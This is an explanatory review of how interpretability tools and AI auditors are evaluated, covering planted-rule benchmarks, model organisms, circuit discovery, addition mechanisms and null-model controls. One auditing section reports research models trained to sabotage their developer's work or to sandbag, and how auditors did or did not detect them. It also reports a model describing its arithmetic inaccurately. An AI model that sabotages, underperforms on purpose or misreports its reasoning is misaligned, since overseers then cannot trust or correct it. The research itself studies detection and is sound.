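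An AI investigator saw ten questions with the model's answers, plus the output of at most one tool on the same questions. It wrote down a rule, and a second AI used the rule to predict the model's answers to 90 new questions. The comparison rests on a mathematical limit. Let D be the ten questions and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new question and Y the model's answer to it. Then

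0 ≤ best possible accuracy with W − best possible accuracy without W ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

where I is the information that W gives about Y beyond what D, V and X already give, measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the tool only repeats what the model has said, I is zero and the tool can't improve the best possible prediction. If it adds 0.02 nats, the gain is at most √0.01, or 10 percentage points.

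The table gives the percentage of correct predictions. The 90% confidence intervals are about two points either way.

| Information added to the ten examples | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Misleading explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
| What the model says when asked why | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |
| Gradients | 77.9 | 75.8 | 77.6 |
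| Sparse autoencoder | 74.9 | 72.0 | 74.9 |
| Logit lens | 74.6 | 72.8 | 75.5 |
| Similarity of activations to input words | 74.6 | 73.5 | 75.1 |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Vote among decision trees that fit (no AI investigator) | 77.1 | 76.3 | 78.5 |

Asking the model was the method most affected by the kind of explanation. It was the best method when the model's answers were truthful and the worst AI-based method when they weren't. Relevance patching, a refined way of using gradients to score how much each fact contributed to an answer, helped in all three cases. Plain gradients helped somewhat less. The other white-box tools made little difference or did slightly worse than no tool.

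The last row gives results for a program that uses no information from inside the model but was written with the foreknowledge that the rule is a decision tree. It finds trees that fit the ten examples and takes a majority vote. It beat the autoencoder, the logit lens and circuit tracing in every column, and nearly equalled relevance patching when explanations were misleading. The program may also search through trees more thoroughly than a language model does, so knowing the form of the answer in advance may not account for its whole advantage.

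For 80 of the car-buying models, Zhong and colleagues also calculated how much of the variation in each tool's scores depended on which fact was being scored, and how much more depended on whether the model's rule used that fact. The figures were 47% and 2% for the logit lens, and 3% and 56% for relevance patching. The logit lens scores mostly reflected what the question mentioned, such as the car's colour, which the investigator could already see.

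Even the best tool, relevance patching, raised accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8% when the rule used four facts and the model gave no explanation. It helped much more with identifying the right facts, raising a combined score for precision and completeness from 34.0% to 56.7%. But the investigator also had to find the right cut-off for each number and the right combination of conditions, and ten examples were too few for that.

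### How planting changes a model

The Pando paper concedes that short rules with labelled facts are artificial, but argues that they make the task easier than a real audit, so a tool that fails on Pando is unlikely to succeed in a real one. This is reasonable if planting a rule leaves the rest of the model intact, but *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) found that it often doesn't. It tested 80 of the released models. Their score for general conversation had dropped to 86% of the original model's, and they scored 47% on a measure of how natural their written reasoning was.

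The researchers then replanted the same rules with a less damaging method. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Some of its poor results in Pando may therefore reflect damage to the models, although this evidence is only correlational. This finding also weakens the argument that an artificial task must be easier.

Planting a behaviour can also make tools look better. According to Sheshadri and colleagues, this kind of training changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations, which may make a planted behaviour easier to find than one that develops gradually. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They gave small models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of bringing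 up submarines in military discussions. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

The tools still did far better on some versions than on others, and the ranking of the methods changed from quirk to quirk. Activation oracles led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time on models trained directly, but 16.3% of the time on models that had learned the quirk only by imitating another model's outputs. The researchers suggest that the direct training texts had an unnatural style, which left a trace in the models trained on them but not in the imitators.

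The best results generally required comparing the altered model with an earlier version without the quirk. Having that version is also a form of foreknowledge, and Szablewski and colleagues note that many real models have no suitable earlier version. They recommend testing every tool on models made in several ways. Sheshadri and colleagues had already varied their methods for the same reason, and say that nobody knows which method produces models most like a future model with a real fault.

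### Games in which there may be nothing to find

Every model in AuditBench has a hidden behaviour that can be described briefly, so a judge can compare the auditor's guess with a reference description. An auditor of a real model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, or whether a sentence could describe it. Some other games include harmless models, so auditors can't assume there is something to find.

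Auditing games with language models have had mixed results. In Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a blue team could not reliably tell which of five models were deliberately underperforming. In Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, a human auditor examined three models trained to sabotage Anthropic's work and two benign ones. Working from an automated agent's tests, the auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

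This problem was easier in one respect, because the saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. Even so, the automated agent alone identified only one of the three. It produced about 2,100 test conversations, and its summaries of individual conversations almost always noted the sabotage. But its overall reports on the other two saboteurs omitted these findings, and those saboteurs' average scores looked like those of the benign models. All five models misbehaved in scattered, erratic ways, which hid the difference between them. The human auditor found the difference by reading the highest-scoring conversations.

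An auditor can also learn a lot from its instructions. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor reads a model's answers and may conclude that the model has no hidden behaviour. But the auditor is told that the model has at most one hidden behaviour, and that a model that has one tends to name it repeatedly. It is also told to commit to an answer even when the evidence is weak. An auditor of an ordinary model would have no reason to assume any of this.

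*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) applies a stricter procedure to clinical prediction models. The researchers planted three kinds of flaw in the models and fixed the rules for judging the auditor before the first run. The auditor, a large language model, had to report in a form that a program could check, which makes it harder to read a vague answer generously. The researchers also included positive and negative controls and compared the auditor with simpler methods. This auditor saw only predictions, but the same precautions would suit an audit of a network's internals.

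### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviour that nobody had planted. They had an AI look for odd behaviour in a model's answers to prompts that came mostly from real users, then edit the prompts to find the cause. For example, when explaining a short program, the model Gemma 3 in 26 of 30 answers gave the wrong range for a function that produces random numbers. When the AI investigator renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30 answers. The old names had apparently caused the mistake.

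The researchers used thousands of such experiments to test three white-box tools: activation oracles, sparse autoencoders, and natural-language autoencoders, which describe an activation in words. A second AI read the conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated whether the edit would change the behaviour. None of the tools improved its predictions, although all three kinds had helped in earlier games with planted behaviours. The researchers got the same result with two target models and predictors from three companies.

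They attribute the difference to what an auditor can look for. In a model with a planted secret, a tool may reveal a concept that appears nowhere in the conversation, which is an obvious clue. In the random-number example, the cause was in the prompt. The tools usually identified both the cause and the behaviour, but rarely connected them. Descriptions from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour.

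This result complicates the explanation of the tool-to-agent gap. AuditBench's investigators had to think of a hypothesis themselves, whereas Karvonen and colleagues supplied one, and the tools still didn't help. But Karvonen and colleagues chose behaviours that a simple edit could explain, and they barred tools that change the model's activations because using one would have come close to running the experiment. We also don't know how accurate the predictions could have been with a perfect tool.

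Researchers sometimes defend these tools as a source of hypotheses that other methods can test. Karvonen and colleagues examined four published cases in which the natural-language autoencoder had suggested why a model behaved strangely. In one, a model answered an English question in Russian because its training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers. In all four cases, Claude Opus could guess the cause from a description of the behaviour alone. The tool may still have saved time, but none of these cases shows that it can suggest a cause nobody would have guessed.

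## Circuits and arithmetic in pretrained language models

Nobody designed the mechanisms of an ordinary language model, so there is no record to check an explanation against. Researchers have mostly worked around this by choosing a task they could write a sensible algorithm for, then looking for that algorithm's steps in the model.

### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known example is *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. In the standard test sentence, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang and colleagues chose this task partly because a person can solve it with a simple algorithm: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that remains.

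They measured success by the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John". Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the average difference was 3.56, and the correct name scored higher in 99.3% of them. This measure makes the model look more reliable than it is. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports that the same model gets 79.7% of such prompts right. That figure is probably lower because the correct name has to score higher than every other token, not only the other name.

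The researchers worked backwards from the output to find the circuit. They replaced one head's direct contribution to a later part of the model with its contribution on a matching sentence with three unrelated names, and checked whether the lead shrank. The resulting circuit had 26 heads in seven groups.

| Heads | Role in the standard sentence |
|---|---|
| Previous token | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
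| Duplicate token | At the second "John", attend to the first one and record where it was |
| Induction | Do the same job by attending to the word after the first "John" |
| S-inhibition | At the final "to", pick up this record and steer the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | Do the name movers' job if those are removed |

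The evidence for some of these roles is good. For example, the duplicate token and induction heads seem to pass on a location rather than a name. When the researchers replaced these heads' output with output from sentences in which the first "John" appeared elsewhere, the lead fell almost as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads. Output from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect.

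The written algorithm guided the search but didn't determine everything the researchers found. Induction heads, already known for continuing repeated phrases, supplied a position here. The backup heads were a surprise. Removing all the name movers at once should have ruined the model's performance, but the lead dropped by only 5% because these backup heads took over.

The circuit alone achieved 87% of the full model's lead. A smaller version without the backup and negative heads did about as well, so this figure can't show that the larger circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues therefore removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether the two behaved alike. They behaved alike when the researchers removed random heads or a whole group. But an automated search found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit and the model,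 almost as large as the original lead.

They also predicted from the circuit that a second "Mary" would cause errors, since the circuit relies on detecting repeated names. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model gave the wrong name a higher probability 23% of the time. Adding an extra "John" instead caused errors only 0.4% of the time. The prediction could have failed, so it is stronger evidence than the 87% figure, although they concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing the circuit.

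The circuit contains only attention heads because the researchers examined nothing else. The model can't do the task without the MLP layers after the first, but they left the question of what those layers contribute for later work.

### Human findings as the answer key

Finding a circuit this way takes a lot of labour, so Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) tried to automate it with a search program, ACDC, which they introduced in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. To test it, they needed circuits that were already known. They used two compiled transformers and three circuits that people had found by hand: the indirect-object circuit, one that completes the documentation of Python functions, and one for a task called Greater-Than. In that task, GPT-2 Small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000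 connections for Greater-Than, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

For the circuits found by hand, this reasoning is circular. People had found them by patching backwards from the output, and ACDC does the same thing faster. Agreement between the two shows that the program reproduces the procedure, but not that the procedure finds the real mechanism. If the human team overlooked a component, a program that correctly finds it will score lower. Conmy and colleagues acknowledge most of this, saying that the published circuits probably contain superfluous connections and lack important ones.

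When ACDC was set to preserve the lead of "Mary" over "John", it also systematically missed the negative name movers, which people had correctly identified. These heads reduce the lead, so discarding them looks harmless by that measure.

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, showed that resembling a reference circuit isn't enough, even if the reference is correct. Circuits found by edge attribution patching (EAP) shared most of their components with reference circuits but often failed to reproduce the model's behaviour. When the task was to choose a verb that agrees with its subject, EAP's circuits didn't work at all until they had about 1,000 connections, partly because EAP scored the single connection from the input to the first MLP layer too low.

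Hanna and colleagues recommend testing faithfulness directly and warn that circuits found by hand may be unreliable as ground truth. But Geng and colleagues found that faithfulness scores can rank a worse circuit above a better one.

### Statistical tests of the published circuits

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, put the answer keys themselves to the test. They asked three things of each circuit:

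- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit should be about as likely to outperform the full model as the reverse.
- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection should matter more than removing a random connection that someone has added to the circuit.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
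|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled transformers | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction, in a toy model | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation, in a toy model | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than, in GPT-2 Small | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Only the circuits written by hand passed every test Shi and colleagues ran, and both circuits from a real language model failed all of them. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit, without making either much less faithful.

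These tests are strict, and failing them doesn't make a circuit worthless. The two GPT-2 circuits were still more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. Passing either of the first two tests means only that the researchers detected no discrepancy, and they didn't measure how often the tests miss a real one.

### Consistent circuits that are not specific

If a circuit explains how a model does a task, roughly the same parts should appear across examples of that task, and different parts for unrelated tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us*, checked both properties in five newer models with two to four billion parameters. Their six tasks included indirect object identification, addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They used EAP-IG and relevance patching to extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then defined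 the task's circuit as the parts that appeared in at least half of them. They did this twice, once with whole heads and MLP layers as the parts and once with single MLP neurons.

| Measure (EAP-IG; relevance patching) | Heads and MLP layers | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Typical share of one example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 88.6%; 78.4% | 3.9%; 4.5% |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing a task's own circuit and not another task's | 0.7; 5.4 points | 29.4; 26.8 points |

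Circuits made of heads and layers are stable, but they depend little on the task. Removing the science-question circuit damages addition about as much as removing the addition circuit does. Circuits made of neurons are task-specific, but hardly any of their neurons recur from one example to the next.

Addition was a partial exception. When Li and Subramani removed only the heads and layers that were in the addition circuit but not in another task's circuit, the models lost 95% of their accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

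The circuits also depended heavily on the method used to find them. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56. Switching methods would therefore typically change the circuit more than keeping EAP-IG and switching tasks.

Tasks with nothing obvious in common can share components, which weakens the common inference from shared components to a shared algorithm. Earlier researchers had found that GPT-2 Medium uses 78% of the same heads for indirect objects as for a question about the colours of objects, and took this as a sign of a shared algorithm. In one Llama model, however, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of them were MLP layers, which the indirect-object study had left out.

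### An AI agent that repeats published analyses

By 2026 researchers were using the same answer keys to grade AI systems that do interpretability research. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built one of these systems and examined how meaningful its grades were.

Their agent, based on Claude Opus 4.1, tried to replicate six published analyses. It received 20 example prompts and the list of components in the published circuit, so it only had to explain the circuit, not find it. For each component it could look at attention patterns, apply the logit lens, patch activations and write new prompts. After each round it proposed several hypotheses and chose further experiments. A second step grouped components with similar explanations. In total the agent made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. GPT-5 then judged which published description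 best matched each explanation.

The agent looked competitive with the human experts, though it rarely matched them perfectly. A much simpler system, which gave the same model one fixed batch of results and immediately asked for an explanation, also looked competitive. The agent had done more of what a good researcher does. For instance, when it studied one name mover head, it tested whether the head still worked when the sentence was about companies. The agent got no credit for this because the grading compared only the conclusions.

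Some of the disagreements came from errors in the answer key. The published analysis of indirect objects in another small model, Pythia-160M, lists head 6 of layer 2 as a previous token head. The agent's experiments didn't consistently support this label, so Haklay and colleagues ran the model on 150 ordinary texts. The head gave most attention to the previous token in only 42% of cases.

They found a similar problem with a circuit that tracks which object is in which box. The original researchers labelled 40 of its attention heads "value fetchers", which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it. On 500 examples, only 12 of the 40 heads attended most strongly to the right object more than half the time, and one of the 40 did so in just 2% of cases. A head can contribute to fetching without giving the object its highest attention, but applying the label to all 40 seems too generous.

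The agent could also have known the answers beforehand. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude what it knew about the indirect-object circuit, without experiments or web access, it recited the published account and correctly gave the layer and head number of all three name movers and all four S-inhibition heads. GPT-5, the judge, also recalled the circuit, but less accurately. This knowledge was not apparent in the agent's work, where Claude never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and still made mistakes. For the box-tracking task, Claude recalled no paper, but from one example it could guess an algorithm much like the published one.

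To find out whether the agent was using its experiments at all, the researchers corrupted them:

result shown = (1 − α) × true result + α × the same numbers in random order

Claude's score fell sharply once α exceeded 0.7, so it must have used the evidence, since pure recall would have given the same score at every α. Below 0.7 the score hardly changed, which is harder to interpret. If a head gives 0.9 of its attention to the right name, then at α = 0.7 that name still shows about 0.27, while some random token shows about 0.63. But only the random token changes from prompt to prompt, so an attentive analyst could still see the pattern across ten prompts. Claude could also have used memory to make up for the weaker evidence, so the experiment doesn't show how much recall contributed.

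### Swapping heads

Haklay and colleagues also proposed a measure that needs no answer key. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should leave the model's output nearly unchanged. They swapped the weights that determine where each head attends, then separately the weights that determine what it copies, and measured how far the model's predictions moved (JSD stands for Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical predictions):

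distance = ½ (√JSD after the first swap + √JSD after the second swap)

A good grouping puts heads with small distances between them in the same group. A standard score for this, the silhouette, runs from −1 to 1 and is high when heads are closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. The agents' groupings can be ranked by this score or by their similarity to the experts' grouping. The last column of the table shows how well the two rankings agreed, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

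| Task | Random groups | Agent's groups, average | Experts' groups | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 Small | −0.28 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.51 |
| Colours of objects | −0.28 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | −0.13 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

The experts' groups scored higher than the agent's average on every task, which suggests that the experts had noticed something real about which heads belong together. But the experts' groups still scored low, and barely above zero on the colours task.

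The measure covers only attention heads. It scores only whether heads belong together, so a perfect grouping with false descriptions of what the heads do would score well. Two heads that hardly affect the output would also look interchangeable, whatever they compute. Part of the evidence that the measure works is that it tends to agree with the experts' groups, so that evidence still depends on the answer known in advance. Haklay and colleagues present the measure as a proof of concept that doesn't solve all the problems they found.

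### How language models add

After the work on modular addition, researchers had something specific to look for in language models, which also have to add, though without a modulus. Three groups gave different descriptions of how language models add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, stayed closest to the toy models. They applied a Fourier transform to the activations for whole numbers in three mid-sized models, GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, and found strong waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. There was also a component that simply grew with the number. A circle combined with steady growth makes a helix, so they described each number as a point on a generalised helix:

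position of a = a fixed matrix × (a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100)

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" proposes that the models add with a version of the Clock algorithm, which turns the helix positions of a and b into the position of a + b. Patching experiments support the helix as a description of how the models represent numbers, and show which layers build the position of the answer. But the experiments couldn't isolate the step that combines the two positions. The disputes over modular addition and group multiplication were about this same step.

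Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, asked whether language models learn a general algorithm for arithmetic or memorise answers, and concluded that they do neither. The researchers found that many individual MLP neurons respond to a simple pattern, such as a result within a certain range or with a certain remainder, and raise the scores of answers that fit it. No neuron is reliable alone, but together they usually give the right answer the highest score. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics".

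Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The researchers replaced the model's MLP layers with a large dictionary of learned features and drew a graph of which features strengthened which others. One path estimated the rough size of the answer, while a parallel path worked out the last digit, using a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. If the first path narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, for example, only 95 also ends in 5. When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one, which the graph didn't show.

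These three accounts rely on earlier findings to different degrees. Kantamneni and Tegmark looked for waves because waves had explained earlier results, and they took their algorithm's name from work on toy models. Nikankin and colleagues didn't start from a Fourier basis, but a person still had to decide which patterns counted as heuristics. Anthropic trained its dictionary on general text without addition in mind, so its approach was the least tied to an expected answer. To interpret the features, however, the researchers plotted each feature's activity on a grid of number pairs in numerical order, the same kind of plot that had revealed the stripes in modular addition.

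The accounts are largely compatible. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 follows a pattern that repeats every ten numbers, and a few waves can produce such a pattern. If we add waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 that all peak at the right last digit, their sum is 3 at that digit and at most 0.5 at any other. The wave with period 100 and the steadily growing component can then supply the answer's rough size. So the short waves could play the role of Anthropic's last-digit path and the other components that of its magnitude path, while Nikankin and colleagues' neurons for remainders and ranges seem to be parts of the same two computations.

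The helix and Anthropic accounts conflict over how a model computes the last digit of a sum. In the helix account, the model adds by rotating around a circle. With a period of 10, each step is 36 degrees, so to add 6 and 9 it combines angles of 216 and 324 degrees. The total is 540 degrees, or 180 after removing a full turn, which is the position of 5. In Anthropic's account, the model seems to have something closer to a stored table, with features for particular pairs of digits. Both methods give 5 and both produce periodic activations, so finding such activations isn't enough to tell which method a model uses. The groups also studied different models, so both accounts could be right.

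An analyst could try to tell whether a model uses a lookup table or a rotation by examining its errors. A faulty table should fail on particular pairs of digits, whereas an imprecise rotation should produce errors that depend on the angle of the answer.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Anthropic's researchers also report a case in which their expectation was wrong. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), a summary of the work for general readers, they had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and deal with the rhyme only at the end of the line, where one path would make sure that the last word made sense and a parallel path would make sure that it rhymed.

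The graph contradicted this, because features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features influenced both the last word and the words leading up to it.

Active features alone would be weak evidence of a plan, since a model might represent possible rhymes without using them. The researchers intervened at the line break to test this. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they added a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme, it wrote a sensible line ending in "green". In both cases the model changed the earlier words to suit the new ending, as expected if it had chosen the ending first.

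The researchers could discover that their expectation was wrong because the graph traced influences on the last word back through every earlier position, including the line break, where they had no reason to look. If they had examined only the end of the line, they would probably have found features for rhyme and for meaning, as they expected.

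## Control experiments that expose false explanations

The rhyme experiment could have proved Anthropic's researchers wrong because its result depended on how the model wrote the line. But some interpretability tests give encouraging results whatever the model is doing. Analysts can detect these tests with a control experiment, which applies the same method where the claimed structure can't exist. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues did this when they tried the coset tests on a group without useful cosets. Others have since run controls on language models, and many apparent findings appeared in the controls too.

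### Patterns that belong to a dataset

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, labelled neurons in the usual way, from the sentences that activated them most. They studied BERT, an early Google language model, using 624,712 sentences from four collections. Among questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in the last layer responded most to those about the meaning of songs. Its top sentences from Wikipedia began with dates, such as "On 15 September 1940", and its top sentences from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. An analyst who had only the Quora questions could reasonably have called it a song neuron.

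To find out how common this was, the researchers judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how each set had been chosen. Some sets contained the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, some contained those that most strongly activated a random direction (an arbitrary mixture of all 768 neurons), and some were drawn at random.

| Where the ten sentences came from | Sets | Both annotators found a pattern | Only one did |
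|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

The random sentences show that the annotators were not just imagining patterns. But random directions did as well as neurons at producing clear patterns, so finding one for a neuron is not evidence that BERT uses that neuron to represent it.

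Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the patterns mainly to the arrangement of sentences in BERT's activations. Similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest in any direction are often neighbours and share a topic. The four collections also occupy separate regions, so the same direction leads to a different topic in each. Similarly, the northernmost towns of Norway might share fishing and those of Italy skiing, but that wouldn't mean latitude stands for fishing in one country and skiing in the other. Annotators also contributed to the problem. One recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, and another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions.

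Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers sorted sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether a given word became steadily more or less common from group to group. This would happen by chance about 1.7% of the time. It happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single collection, and for 1.9% in all four collections. That 1.9% is far above chance, because four independent coincidences would occur only about once in 13 million pairs.

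Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing every interpretation on several datasets. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) describes checking that each neuron's top prompts came from at least two parts of a varied collection. This offers some protection, but two parts may be too few, since the apparent meaning of neuron 221 changed across three datasets.

Expecting a particular answer makes this mistake more likely, since an analyst who hoped to find a song neuron would have little reason to check a second dataset. Blinding would not have caught the mistake, because the annotators already didn't know how each set had been chosen and still found patterns in most of the neurons.

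### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in its brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan measures so many places that some will fit any pattern by chance, and the analysis did not correct for this.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) fed 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with random weights. Several of the main directions in its activations correlated significantly with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted this better than chance.

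Their remedy is to compare the trained network with a null model, which is a network or dataset that lacks the structure the analyst is looking for. The analyst randomises the network many times, applies the same method to each copy, and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + number of random copies)

With the 20 copies that Méloux and colleagues used, p can't fall below 1/21, or 0.048. The trained network therefore has to beat all 20 to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

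Probes for sentiment beat random guessing by a wide margin in every layer of the trained BERT, but no layer passed the new test. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun or verb, passed only in the middle layers. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The trained model's lead over the random copies grew in the later layers, and a layer fails if even one copy scores well by chance.

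The comparison with the salmon is slightly misleading, because a random network does contain information about its input, whereas a dead brain contains none about a photograph. The network gives each word its own list of numbers, so "dreadful" and "wonderful" produce different activations, and a probe can learn which activations go with bad reviews. The probe's success shows that the information is present, but not that the network learned to represent it.

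The choice of null model therefore depends on the claim. Shuffling the labels tests whether the probe has found any relationship. Randomising every weight tests whether training made a difference. In a third experiment, Méloux and colleagues probed a small language model for the locations of named places and compared it with copies in which they had randomised everything except the embeddings. This tested what the later layers add to the information already in the embeddings, and probes on the trained model's last layers did perform better than those on the random copies.

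### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Sparse autoencoders need a similar control, because they might find features even in networks that have learned none. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised copies of them. A larger language model then wrote a description of each feature and used it to predict where the feature would be active.

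In the largest model, the descriptions worked about as well for the random copies as for the trained network. The gap was wider in small models. In a harsher control, the researchers gave a word new random numbers every time it appeared, so nothing about the text stayed consistent. The predictions were then close to chance, which shows that the score can detect a complete absence of structure.

Heap and colleagues offer a reply on behalf of the autoencoders. Language may already consist of many features that are each active only rarely, and a random network may preserve this. Suppose that an input x is a sum of a few such features, so that x = Dz + noise, where z is a list of mostly zeros and the columns of D are the features' directions. Multiplying by any weight matrix W gives

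Wx = (WD)z + W × noise

The result is still a sum of the same few features, now along different directions. An autoencoder that finds these features correctly describes the random network's activations. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, but in the researchers' toy experiments, a random network with one seemed to preserve this kind of structure too, and perhaps to increase it.

The scores also didn't capture a difference between the features. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. In the random copies, features mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth. A high score for a feature that means "the word 'bank'" is correct, but it isn't evidence of anything the network computed.

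Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language model unchanged. They first tested four common designs on artificial data with 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, all four designs reproduced about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

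They then trained autoencoders on real activations from the language model Gemma 2 while keeping some parts of each autoencoder random. One version had fixed random directions, and another had fixed random rules for when each feature is active. A third could adjust its directions, but each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point.

| Measure | Partly random autoencoders | Fully trained |
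|---|---|---|
| Share of variance reproduced | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Quality of automatic descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Finding known concepts with single features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This is a serious problem for anyone who uses these measures to show that an autoencoder has found a model's real features. But the third version is less random than it sounds. A direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and still reach 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting point, which is a strong match in a space with thousands of dimensions. The third version is therefore a weak control for the claim that training finds anything, though it is a good one for the narrower claim that training finds exact directions.

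Expectation has little effect on these results. The language model wrote the descriptions without a preferred hypothesis or any information about whether the network was trained, so the assessment was in effect already blind. Only the scores from the random versions revealed the problem. Expectation matters more with probes because a person chooses the concept. Someone who expects a model to represent sentiment may be satisfied once a probe does better than guessing.

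### A patch that creates its own effect

Patching along a direction can activate an inactive part of the network. Interventions are therefore less safe than expected, because they can change the answer even when the component they target merely contains information and doesn't normally affect the answer.

Suppose a layer has two activations, d and m. The value of d is 1 if the input has some property and −1 if it doesn't, while m is 0 for every input. Later layers use m but not d, so they get no information about the property from this layer.

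Now we take an input that has the property, with activations (1, 0), and patch it into one that lacks it, with activations (−1, 0). We patch only along the diagonal direction v = (1, 1)/√2, which means replacing the part of the activations that lies along v:

patched = base + (source · v − base · v) × v = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The difference in d now affects m, so later layers receive a 1 where they have always received a 0, and the model's answer changes.

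| What we replace | d | m | Does the answer change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | – |
| d | 1 | 0 | No |
| m | −1 | 0 | No |
| Both | 1 | 0 | No |
| The part along (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| The part along (1, −1)/√2 | 0 | −1 | Yes, the opposite way |

An analyst who tried only the first diagonal would conclude that the layer represents the property and that the model relies on it.

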